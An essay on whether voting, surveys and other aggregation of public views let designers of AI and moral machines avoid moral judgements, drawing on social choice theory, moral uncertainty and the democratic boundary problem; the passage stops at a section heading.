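# Can voting and other collective procedures spare the designers of machines a moral judgement?

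## What does it mean to let society choose a machine's values?

Some machines have to act on moral questions that their designers would rather not settle alone. Some proposals have the designers consult the public, by survey, vote, preference data or citizens' assembly, and build the combined answer into the machine. The default driving style of a self-driving car is a small example. Driving fast saves the passengers time, but driving more slowly uses less energy and pollutes less, which is better for nearly everybody else. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2016 study by Mersky and Samaras that found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on the car's programming, which adds up to a great deal of energy across a worldwide fleet.

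The manufacturer could leave the setting to the passengers, but some passengers never touch the settings, so somebody has to pick a default. An engineer may reasonably feel that a career in control software confers no special authority to weigh ten minutes of a commuter's time against the quality of other people's air. The engineer could propose that the car learn from the way its passengers usually set it, or that the company poll the town or the whole country. Any of these would produce a default that the engineer did not pick, but it is less clear that the engineer would have avoided a moral judgement. Deciding that the car should learn only from its passengers, for example, gives no say to the people who live beside the road.

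### Machine ethics and value alignment

Two research fields deal with such decisions. One is machine ethics, which Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, described as a field that "seeks to implement moral decision-making faculties in computers and robots". It was about what machines do, whereas computer ethics had mostly been about what people do with them. In one everyday example, Colin Allen's credit card failed at a petrol station at the end of a drive from Texas to California, because the card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. The stakes were low, but Allen and colleagues also asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they loved a life-saving operation.

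The same three researchers, in *Artificial morality* (2005), sorted designs for moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones. In a top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the software, which uses it to rank the available actions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave from examples or feedback, a little as a child does. A hybrid design combines the two. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 such machines and described the drawbacks of each approach. Top-down machines are predictable, but somebody must interpret a general principle before it can be coded, and the principle can lose its meaning in the process. Bottom-up machines need consistently labelled data, and they may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in their training.

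The other field is value alignment, the effort to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical question, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to encode. The border between alignment and machine ethics is blurry, but Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish the two by method. They describe machine ethics as giving the machine explicit moral reasoning, while alignment work mostly aims for acceptable behaviour by having systems learn from human feedback, without spelling out a moral theory.

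Gabriel thinks programmers cannot avoid choosing values by having a machine learn them from people, because the question of what to align the system with "simply returns in different guises". For example, which moral expert should the machine imitate? If it learns from a large body of recorded behaviour, should that include the behaviour of sociopaths, and who decides?

A predetermined view is an ethical position that designers or experts choose without consulting the public's views, and a top-down design normally starts from one. Social aggregation means combining many people's views into one result that guides the machine. Seth Baum observed that much bottom-up work amounts to social aggregation, though its literature rarely describes it that way. A machine that learns its morals from many people ends up with some blend of theirs, and the machine's design determines the blend.

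### An idealised public and an actual one

The most ambitious proposal for consulting humanity, and one of the oldest, is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It concerns what a hypothetical superintelligence, a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, should aim at. Yudkowsky thought it should not just do what people ask for, because people are often wrong about what will get them what they want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

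Extrapolation takes this much further. The machine would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might offset a faint, muddled one of 60%. The result could also rewrite or replace the procedure that produced it.

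Yudkowsky wanted the programmers' own morals to play as small a part as possible, since programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". But he acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The essay was provisional, and he called it obsolete in the text itself. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central idea and presents it as a goal only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it.

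*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) is about actual publics and more ordinary systems. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when an operator supervises an automatic system and can correct it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This works well when nobody disputes the goal, as on a plane, where everyone wants to land. But the people affected by a news filter or a fleet of driverless cars want different things. Society then has to agree on how to trade off values such as security and privacy, and on how to distribute the benefits and burdens. For instance, it has to decide how to divide the safety gains of driverless cars between passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan therefore describes society in the loop as human in the loop plus a social contract.

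Regulators already make such trades. A speed limit of zero and a ban on cars would end road accidents, but regulators choose less restrictive rules. Rahwan suggests computational social choice, the study of algorithms for combining people's preferences, as one possible tool for negotiating these trades between the groups concerned. He grants that the public cannot be well informed about every policy question, but holds that experts alone cannot dictate what a society's values should be.

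### Three reasons to ask

Seth Baum finds three justifications for letting society choose a machine's values. The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It would be unfair for a few designers to impose their ethics on everyone else, much as it was unfair to tax American colonists who had no representation. The abstention justification is that designers may be unused to moral questions, or may doubt that anyone has a moral theory good enough to program, and so would like to leave the choice to society. The wise-crowd justification is that pooling many people's views gives better results than relying on one person's, since it may smooth out individual error and eccentricity.

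Calling a crowd's choice of driving default wise requires a standard for judging that choice. Suppose a national poll favours the car's slow setting. That result is better than the engineer's own pick by emissions, but not by hours saved. If "better" just means "closer to what the crowd favours", the crowd cannot be wrong, and calling it wise adds nothing. A crowd that guesses an animal's weight can be wise in a substantial sense, because the animal can be weighed to check the guess. For the driving default, somebody has to supply the standard, and it cannot come from the same poll. It has to be a view settled beforehand, which the procedural justification was meant to avoid.

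A believer in moral truth might reply that there is a right answer about driving speeds, unknown to any one person, and that crowds tend to find it. That is coherent, but the designer would need some reason to think crowds do tend to find it, and evidence of a good record on moral questions requires a way of telling which past answers were good. Seth Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that it may turn out that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences". Pooling would then make things worse, but that judgement also requires a moral standard. Crowds may still be wise, but their wisdom is an empirical claim relative to a moral standard, so it cannot excuse a designer from having one. The case for asking society must therefore rest on fairness and abstention.

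### The relocation claim

A normative commitment is any position on what is right, good or fair that a design takes, whether or not anyone states it. The relocation claim is that collective procedures move moral choices to other parts of the design rather than removing them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik write that turning from explicit moral theory to aggregating human preferences does not remove the moral terrain but "merely relocates it". The argument for this claim, most of which is in Seth Baum's paper, has five steps.

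1. Society has no single aggregate moral view.
2. Different ways of forming an aggregate view make the machine behave differently.
3. Somebody must choose among those ways before the procedure runs.
4. That choice is moral and not merely technical.
5. So the procedure does not remove moral choice from the designer.

Ways of letting society choose a machine's values differ in whose views count (standing), how the designer finds out what those people think (measurement), and which function turns their many answers into one (the aggregation rule).

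Consensus would refute premise 1. If everyone who might plausibly be asked gave the same answer, however they were asked, there would be a single aggregate view and nothing to combine. Seth Baum accepts this, saying that where measurement yields consensus, "aggregation is irrelevant". Some questions surely meet this condition, since few people want a car to swerve at pedestrians for fun. But people have to agree on what the machine will do, and often they agree only on the wording of a principle. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that the documents converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but diverged substantially over what the principles mean and how to apply them. The premise is therefore best judged one question at a time. It is probably true of driving defaults and false of gratuitous swerving.

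Premise 2 can fail even where people disagree, because two aggregate views may rest on different reasons and still recommend the same act. If the passengers, the town and the country would all choose the slow setting under every method of asking and counting that anyone would defend, the engineer's choice of method does not affect the car's setting. One can check this for a simple enough machine by running the alternatives and comparing the results. Nobody can do so for a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky left open whether different starting definitions of volition would lead to different stable endpoints or "all converge to essentially the same endpoint".

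The way to refute premise 3 would be to let the procedure choose its own rules, but this runs into an old problem about voting on who may vote. As Seth Baum points out, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A procedure can revise its membership and rules, but the first revision has to use the members and rules it started with. Coherent extrapolated volition is the hardest case for the premise because it allows the outcome to rewrite the whole design, yet Yudkowsky concedes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". A defender could still hope that the starting point stops mattering after enough revisions, but that hope concerns premise 2, because it amounts to saying that different starting points lead to the same behaviour.

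Premise 4 would be false if a designer could pick a procedure on grounds that involve no view about what is right, good or fair. Sometimes this is possible. If only one candidate procedure can run on the available hardware, or if two differ in price but in nothing that affects anyone else, the choice is technical. But a choice can raise moral questions even when the designer's reason for it is technical. An engineer who polls only car owners, because the company already has their email addresses, is thinking about cost, but the poll still leaves out cyclists and children on foot, and the resulting default may suit them badly. Choosing the procedure by lot does not help much, since somebody has to decide which procedures to include in the draw.

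The premises also fall slightly short of the conclusion, because Premise 3 requires only that somebody choose, while the conclusion is about the designer. If a legislature has fixed who must be consulted and how to count their answers, the designer may have little left to decide. The moral choice has still only moved, in this case to the legislature, but many people would welcome that move. So the argument supports its conclusion as worded only where designers set up the procedure themselves.

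Even if all of that is granted, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It says that some normative commitments remain once society has been given the choice, but these may still be fewer or less disputed than before. The abstention justification requires that the designer have no moral choice left to make, and Seth Baum says flatly that it fails. The fairness justification requires less. Baum's paper allows that consulting society "at most" reduces the extent to which designers impose their own views, and a reduction might be well worth having.

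A poll may well require more moral judgements than it replaces, even if people dispute them less. An engineer who sets the driving default alone takes one position, on time against pollution, while one who runs a poll takes at least three, on whom to ask, how to ask them and how to count the answers. The poll's advantage, if it has one, is that people who disagree about the speed might all accept one vote for each adult. Gabriel hopes for this kind of agreement, on processes that people with different moral beliefs can each regard as fair. Seth Baum is more doubtful, because some of the hardest disputes arise with either approach. A designer who programs the car to maximise welfare must decide whether the welfare of future generations counts, and one who consults society must decide whether future generations get a voice. It is not obvious that people agree more about the second question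 than the first.

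## Can counting people's views replace weighing moral considerations?

The poll about driving speeds asks people to settle a single trade-off between time and pollution. Other decisions that designers would like to hand over involve more considerations. Suppose a social media company wants a machine to decide whether users may post "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, fleeing an attack. Her dignity, the historical record and the public's access to that record all matter to the decision. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines such considerations into one verdict, from social aggregation, which combines people's views. They argue that counting people's answers cannot replace weighing the considerations, even when nobody can agree on how to weigh dignity against history.

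### A model of one moral decision

Their model of a decision has a set of options A, a context c, and a set F of factors, which are potentially relevant facts about the options. Here the options are to censor the post or publish it, and the context is a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. The factors include the hour of posting, the author's name, the child's nakedness and the picture's historical importance. The machine works in three stages.

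In the evaluation stage, a function f_M picks out the morally relevant factors for each option in that context. It might keep the nudity in a picture and ignore the hour it was posted. In the numerical version of the model, another function, v_M, scores each option on those factors. In the assessment stage, a function a_M determines which options are permissible, for example by permitting only those with a positive score. In the decision stage, d_M selects from the permissible options, and may take account of ordinary aims such as efficiency. If no option is permissible, the machine needs a fallback, which could be to take the least objectionable option, ask a person or defer the decision. Deferring is not neutral for a moderation machine, because the picture is either online or offline in the meantime.

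Assessment is separate from evaluation because an option can be better than another without being the only permissible one. In one illustration, censoring gets 3 "moral points" and publishing gets 4. If any positive score is enough to make an option permissible, both are permissible and publishing is merely preferable.

Something has to be combined at several points in this process, and Kevin Baum and Slavkovik define three functions for the purpose. A value aggregation function v takes a list of values, such as one option's scores on dignity, access and history, and returns a single overall value. It has to meet four conditions:

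- Idempotence: v(x) = x. If only one value is relevant, it is also the overall value.
- Neutrality: v(x₁, …, xₖ, y) = v(x₁, …, xₖ) if y is morally neutral. Adding something that does not matter changes nothing.
- Positive responsiveness: v(x₁, …, xₖ, y) > v(x₁, …, xₖ) if y is morally positive. Adding something good always makes the total better.
- Pareto: raising one of the values and leaving the rest alone never lowers the total.

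They consider these conditions minimal but acknowledge that some philosophers, most famously Taurek, doubt that anyone should combine values in this way at all.

A choice aggregation function f takes a profile P = (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ), which holds one ranking of the options for each of n people, and returns a set f(P) of one or more winning options. Arguably the easiest condition to defend is unanimity, which requires that if everybody ranks the same option first, that option alone wins.

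An uncertainty aggregation function u is for a machine that is unsure of the facts, or unsure which moral view is right:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

To score an option, the machine takes the option's value for each pairing of a possible context with a moral view, multiplies it by the probability of that pairing, and adds up the results. Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to the readers being adults and 30% to their being young schoolchildren. It gives publishing a value of 1 for adults and −3 for children, and gives censoring 0 either way. Publishing then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, so the machine censors the picture, although publishing would be better in the more likely context.

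### One photograph and several verdicts

For the photograph itself, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik mark each option as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (0) on three factors.

| Factor | Censor | Publish |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | + | − |
| Is in the public domain | 0 | + |
| Is historically relevant | − | + |

Counting the plus marks gives 1 for censoring and 2 for publishing. Under a priority rule, only the most decisive factor for each option counts. In the paper's example, historical relevance is decisive for censoring and nakedness for publishing, so both options get a minus and the rule ties them. The tie arises because the decisive factor differs between the options. Censoring would win if nakedness were decisive for both, and publishing would win if historical relevance were.

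The assessment stage can change the outcome again. If an option needs at least two plus marks to be permissible, publishing is the only permissible option. If a single minus mark vetoes an option, neither option is permissible and the machine has to use its fallback.

The four conditions on value aggregation rule out both of the scoring rules just described, but they don't single out one rule to use instead. Counting plus marks gives a lone minus a score of zero, which breaks idempotence. Under the priority rule, an extra plus on a lesser factor makes no difference, which breaks positive responsiveness. Adding up the marks, with a plus as 1 and a minus as −1, satisfies all four conditions and gives 0 for censoring and 1 for publishing. But the conditions also allow a rule that gives harm more weight, by counting each minus as −2, adding up, and halving any negative total so that a lone minus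 still scores −1. That rule gives −0.5 for censoring and 0 for publishing. If an option is permissible only when its score is positive, simple addition permits publishing and the second rule permits neither option. The conditions therefore leave open how much a harm weighs against a benefit, which is what people disagree about.

The result depends on the choice of factors as much as on the arithmetic. The initial list also includes the fact that the picture shows a living person, but the table has no row for it. If this fact counted for censoring and against publishing, each option would have two plus marks, and simple addition would now favour censoring by 1 to 0.

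### Voting on reasons or on results

A designer might reply that the machine need not weigh these considerations. People could vote on the photograph, each weighing dignity against history privately and by whatever method they like, and the machine would only count the votes.

Counting people's views moves the weighing from the machine to the voters, but the designer still has to decide what to ask them. Suppose a company publishes a shocking image only if the image has historical value and its value outweighs the exposure of the person in it. Three moderators vote. The first accepts both claims. The second thinks the image has historical value, but not enough to justify the exposure. The third thinks its value as a warning about chemical weapons justifies the exposure, but would not call that historical value.

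| | Has historical value | Value outweighs exposure | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Moderator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Moderator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every moderator is consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two reasons for publishing and a majority rejects publication. The picture stays up if the company counts votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion itself, but comes down if it counts votes on the result.

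*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the term "discursive dilemma" for cases where voting on the reasons for a decision gives a different result from voting on the decision itself. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts, where a majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority that the defendant's conduct breached it, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. The two methods can conflict even when everyone agrees on the decision. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim has majority support, and voting on the reasons commits the group to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

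List and Pettit prove that switching from majority voting to another procedure does not get rid of the problem. They set three conditions for a procedure that turns people's yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions into judgements for the group. It should work whatever consistent views people hold (universal domain), give the same result if people swap views with one another (anonymity), and give the same verdict on any two propositions with exactly the same supporters (systematicity). No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction. The theorem is related to Arrow's better-known one about combining rankings.

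So the company has to give something up. It could let one senior moderator decide, but then it would not be treating the moderators equally. It could have them talk until their views line up along a single dimension, which would make majority voting consistent, but talking may not have that effect. It could endorse a claim only if a large enough supermajority accepts it. With three propositions, consistency requires more than two thirds, which here means all three moderators. They are not unanimous about any of the propositions, so the company would not reach a decision about the picture. It could also avoid inconsistency by having them vote on the reasons and deducing the result, but somebody has to say which propositions are the reasons, and List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" that would identify them. A moderator may be more certain that the picture should stay up than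 of any particular argument for it.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), who support social choice methods, cite the same result in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They answer that social choice theory also provides tools for thinking about such inconsistencies and preventing them. It does, but these tools show what is lost under each procedure, and the company still has to decide which loss it minds least. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik present their view as opposed to this paper's, but the disagreement seems smaller than they suggest. Conitzer and colleagues also treat who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it as questions that designers still have to settle.

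*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) calculates how often voting on the reasons and voting on the result would produce different outcomes when two reasons are jointly required. In large groups, the two methods disagree in about 25% of cases if every combination of individual judgements is equally likely, and in 12.5% if every probability distribution over those judgements is equally likely. But if each person independently has a 60% chance of accepting each reason, only about 36% will accept both, so a large group will almost certainly approve the reasons and reject the result. These figures come from assumptions about voters, not observations of them, but they suggest that the moderators' predicament is not a fluke.

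List connects the two methods with rival political ideals. On what he calls the minimal liberal account, a group should decide only what to do and leave people's reasons private, since they may agree on an action but find one another's reasons offensive. On the comprehensive deliberative account, a decision is legitimate only if the group has also decided on its reasons and can defend them publicly. A company that chooses between the methods is therefore taking a position on what a fair decision requires. If it thinks it owes users an explanation when it removes their posts, it has grounds to vote on the reasons. If it wants people of different faiths and politics to live with the same rules, it may prefer to vote on the result.

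The choice of level sometimes looks more technical. Suppose each member of a large committee has a 65% chance of being right about each of two factual claims, independently of the other. If both claims are true, each member has only a 42% chance of accepting both, so a single vote on whether both are true will nearly always give the wrong answer, though separate votes on the claims would nearly always get them right. In other cases a single vote works better. A space agency's board may be good at sensing that something is wrong with a shuttle but bad at identifying the faulty part. It would then ground a dangerous shuttle if it voted on the shuttle as a whole, but clear it if it voted on each part. A designer could choose between the methods on such evidence without taking any moral view, at least if mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Whether a picture is historic may be partly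 a question of this kind, but whether its value outweighs a child's exposure is not, because nobody has a record of correct answers against which to check the moderators.

Designers might also try to avoid a moral judgement by merging people's rules without a vote. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, imagine a police robot that catches a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One stakeholder's rule is to call the police about any illegal activity, and another's is to alert the parents if a child is responsible. The robot should not do both. Their algorithm treats the more specific rule as an exception, so the robot calls the police about adults and the parents about children. This works when one rule is more specific than the other and the stakeholder with the general rule would accept exceptions. It cannot reconcile a stakeholder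 who wants the police called about every illegal activity with one who always wants the parents called. The method also has a moral view built in. It requires that the merged rules not simply override any stakeholder's rule, and Ozaki and colleagues justify this by citing the philosopher Hare's idea that morality gives everyone's interests equal weight.

### Moral theories as voters

Voting methods can also be applied to moral theories instead of people. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare a person who is unsure which moral theory is true to a society choosing between policies. Each theory's ranking of the options is treated as a vote and weighted by the person's credence in the theory, meaning their degree of belief that it is true. A designer could set the weights by introspection or use a survey to estimate how much public support each theory has. Using a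 survey mixes social and moral aggregation, since people's views determine how much weight each theory gets.

The simplest method is to follow whichever theory one has the most credence in, but the result depends on how one divides theories up. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the most wellbeing, and 40% in a theory that forbids the killing, so under this method she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and splits her credence evenly between them. Both versions still favour killing, but each now has only 30%, so under the same method she should not kill, even though nothing relevant to her decision has changed.

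MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness where possible. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it under that theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory. This is the uncertainty function u with the context held fixed, and it gives the same answer however finely Sophie divides utilitarianism. Their main argument is that moral uncertainty is like uncertainty about facts. Somebody deciding whether to eat chicken may suspect that chickens are persons in the morally important sense, without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if what they ought to do depended on which it was.

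However, the method requires numbers on a common scale. Kant ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. Even when two theories have numerical scales, it is hard to say whether killing one person to save fifty is more wrong for a believer in rights than refusing is for a utilitarian.

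Supposing one has a common scale, a theory with very high stakes can take over. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room it can see a collapsed person. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian would go left, to save two people on average. On a strict theory of duty, the robot must save the person it can see. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in the theory of duty, which Szabo and colleagues score on a much larger scale:

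| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Duty (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right. On these figures it would keep going right until its credence in the theory of duty fell below about 1 in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism, and think it defeats the democratic purpose of including several moral views, especially if the credences reflect what the robot's stakeholders believe. They propose ranking options by their weighted median score instead, a method they prove is never fanatical. In this case utilitarianism has 99% of the weight, so the median scores are −1 for left and −2 for right, and the robot goes left.

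The median also has a drawback, because it would give the same answer even if the 1% theory judged the left room a million times worse. Some people will find that reassuring, and others will think it reckless to ignore a small chance of doing something terrible. Democracies face a similar dispute when a minority objects very strongly to something the majority mildly wants. Choosing between the average and the median means taking a side in this dispute.

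Where theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, which scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Suppose the company can also publish the photograph behind a warning, and spreads its credence over three outlooks:

| Outlook | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | 40% | censor, warn, publish |
| Free expression | 35% | publish, warn, censor |
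| Caution | 25% | warn, publish, censor |

The warning has a credence-weighted score of 1.25, compared with 0.95 for publishing and 0.8 for censoring, so it wins the Borda count. A company that followed only the outlook in which it had the most credence would censor the picture, even though the other two outlooks rank censoring last.

In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says he prefers Borda mainly because becoming more confident in a theory should never make the overall ranking worse by that theory's standards. Few voting rules have this property. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, instead prefers a rule that compares options two at a time. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that a person who follows either their favourite theory or the Borda count can end up making a series of choices that is worse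 according to every theory they find at all credible. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) makes the most sweeping objection, arguing that expected choiceworthiness is undefined even on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every theory of how to act under moral uncertainty has pathological results. This literature therefore offers designers no agreed neutral way to combine moral theories.

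Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tested the idea on data from the Moral Machine survey, in which people chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. They kept the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas. They wrote six principles, three of them versions of utilitarianism, and calculated how often each person's choices fitted each principle. They used these scores to divide 100 delegates among the principles in an imaginary parliament, which decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by Borda count or by following the largest group of delegates.

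The Borda count seemed to respect more principles on average. But the number respected, out of six, varied between cases with a standard deviation of about one, and Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to discuss whether Borda was significantly better. They mainly concluded that the method depends heavily on how the principles are formulated. They argued this from the test's design and did not report rerunning the parliament with different formulations.

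The details of the test support them. One principle is to save the most years of life. The researchers assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85. Saving one child therefore saves 75 years and saving two seniors saves 50, so this principle favours the child, while the principle of saving the most human lives favours the seniors. The researchers left out virtue ethics, which concerns good character, because it is hard to formalise, so people who think in those terms had no delegates. The scoring also gives more weight to outlooks that are listed in several versions. A choice could fit more than one principle, so a respondent who saved the larger group of people would usually raise the scores of two kinds of utilitarianism at once. If the researchers had listed only one kind, utilitarians would have had fewer seats even if everyone had given the same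 answers.

### Proof or description?

Every stage of Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's model calls for a function that somebody has to choose, but this does not prove the relocation claim, because the model is flexible enough to describe any procedure. A simple referendum fits it if people's votes are treated as the only morally relevant factor and the option with the most votes as the permissible one. A coin toss fits it too. The fact that all procedures fit the model therefore doesn't show that they have any interesting property in common. For the relocation claim, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik rely mostly on Seth Baum's earlier argument, to which they add a map of where the choices can be. The map is still useful because it shows that a referendum's designer has taken the view that only votes should count. They worry that such views can otherwise stay hidden inside a learned model.

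List and Pettit prove their theorem, but it applies only when people vote on several connected propositions and may hold any consistent combination of views. If the company only ever asks whether a given picture should stay up, there is just one proposition, and a majority vote on it cannot produce a contradiction.

That escape is hard to keep up over many decisions. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When they have to decide in September whether to cut other spending, their earlier votes leave them little choice. A company's users might likewise vote one month to keep up pictures of war crimes and another month to take down those of naked children. "Napalm Girl" is both, so the two votes conflict. No company can hold a vote on every post, so its machine has to extend old votes to new pictures. That requires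 a view of which similarities matter, such as the nakedness, the history or the likely audience. These are the factors that f_M was supposed to pick out, and the votes alone do not determine them.

So the claim that counting cannot replace weighing is true of the system as a whole, because somebody has to do the weighing, but it is less clearly true of the designer. If engineers put the photograph to a vote, the voters, rather than the engineers, have to weigh a child's dignity against the memory of a war. The engineers still have to decide whether to ask about the reasons or the result, and how the machine should treat pictures nobody has voted on. They may well feel more comfortable with those questions, but with the three moderators, the choice between asking about reasons and asking about the result was enough to determine whether the picture stayed up.

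## Whose views count?

The three moderators who voted on "Napalm Girl" had votes because the company had hired them. The woman in the photograph had no vote, and neither did the site's users. If the company asked its users to vote on who should have a say, it would already have decided that users, and not the people in the pictures they post, should settle that question.

A group cannot vote on its own membership until it has members, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018). An old-style unionist might want a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist regards both boundaries as arbitrary. Both can be sincere democrats, but no referendum will settle their dispute, because they disagree about who should vote in it.

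Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering article on the problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it. If the people affected by a decision should make it, somebody must first decide who is affected, and presumably the affected people should decide that too, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to vote on who ought to be included. That question should be settled by argument, just as no utilitarian would settle what wellbeing is by choosing the definition that maximises wellbeing. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), Arrhenius had also claimed that the regress ends once everybody is included. He later withdrew this claim because nothing guarantees that the group will grow at each step. For example, a company's staff could vote every time that only staff may vote.

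The reply may work for democratic theory, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to avoid a moral judgement, because it stops the regress with a theory of who ought to have a say. Arrhenius would test that theory against people's considered judgements about democracy and power, so a designer who follows him has to do some moral philosophy before anyone votes.

### Affected or subjected?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision relevantly affects should have influence over it, and more influence the more it affects them. Arrhenius points out that Icelanders should have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but perhaps should have one over the teachers' hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer. He also imagines the United States holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test in Nevada would kill Americans, while fallout from a test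 near the Mexican border would drift over Mexico and kill only Mexicans. Americans vote to test near the border. If each country's residents are the right people to decide what it does, there is nothing undemocratic about this result.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin explains why it once made sense to hold votes among neighbours. People who live close together tend to deal with one another often, predictably and on many matters. In a closed country, such as Japan before Commodore Perry arrived, nearly everyone affected by the laws also lived under them. Trade, pollution and war now reach much further, so living nearby is a poor guide to who is affected. Polling a town about a car's default driving style still makes sense for noise and danger, which are local, but not for carbon dioxide.

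Robert Nozick objected to the principle by asking whether four men who propose to the same woman should get to vote on whom she marries, since her choice affects them all. Arrhenius answers that influence need not take the form of a vote. The suitors may send flowers and poems, and the woman has a veto. David Miller objected that one cannot tell who is affected until the decision has been made. For example, if one policy gives group X 10 units of benefit and takes 10 from group Y, while the other gives X 5 and leaves Y as it was, Y seems to be affected only if the first policy wins. But Arrhenius counts people as affected if the options differ in value for them. The two policies differ by 10 units for Y, so Y counts as affected whichever policy wins.

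These replies work, I think most readers would grant, only if one can say which effects are relevant.

They leave open, for instance, whether disgust counts. Arrhenius thinks that even if your taste in books makes me miserable, I should have no say in what you read. A company that polls people about "Napalm Girl" has to take a similar position on readers offended by the nudity. Arrhenius leaves the full list of relevant effects to later work.

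The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which everyone whom a rule would bind should have a vote on it. It draws on the idea, familiar from Rousseau and Kant, that free people give laws to themselves. Supporters also like that it seems to fit existing electorates. Goodin and Arrhenius test that fit in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022). If Sweden forbids anyone in the world to run a betting website, the law claims to bind everyone, so everyone should apparently have a vote on it. If a pollution law binds only polluters, the electorate is too small, because the people who drink the water get no vote.

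Supporters can answer that such a law binds everyone conditionally, because anyone who ran a factory would be forbidden to pollute. But then Swedish traffic law also binds Australians, who would have to obey it if they drove in Sweden. Restricting the vote to residents would exclude them, but it assumes the boundary the principle was supposed to justify. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) that it may be best to treat being subject to a law as one way of being affected by it.

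The two principles lead to very different answers about machines. A moderation rule binds the people who post pictures but not Phan Thi Kim Phúc, though it affects her more than almost anyone. A default driving style binds nobody, since passengers can change it, but it affects the people who live beside the road and breathe the exhaust.

Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues that we cannot settle who decides without also settling where the decision applies and which issues are open to decision. *Defining the demos* argues that only agents can have a vote, and that some who have interests are not agents. It proposes limiting what voters may do to others, much as the law limits what individuals may do. A company could follow this by letting users vote on most pictures but forbidding them to publish certain pictures of children.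 That would protect children without giving them votes, but the prohibition would be a view fixed before the vote.

### How the machine's behaviour changes

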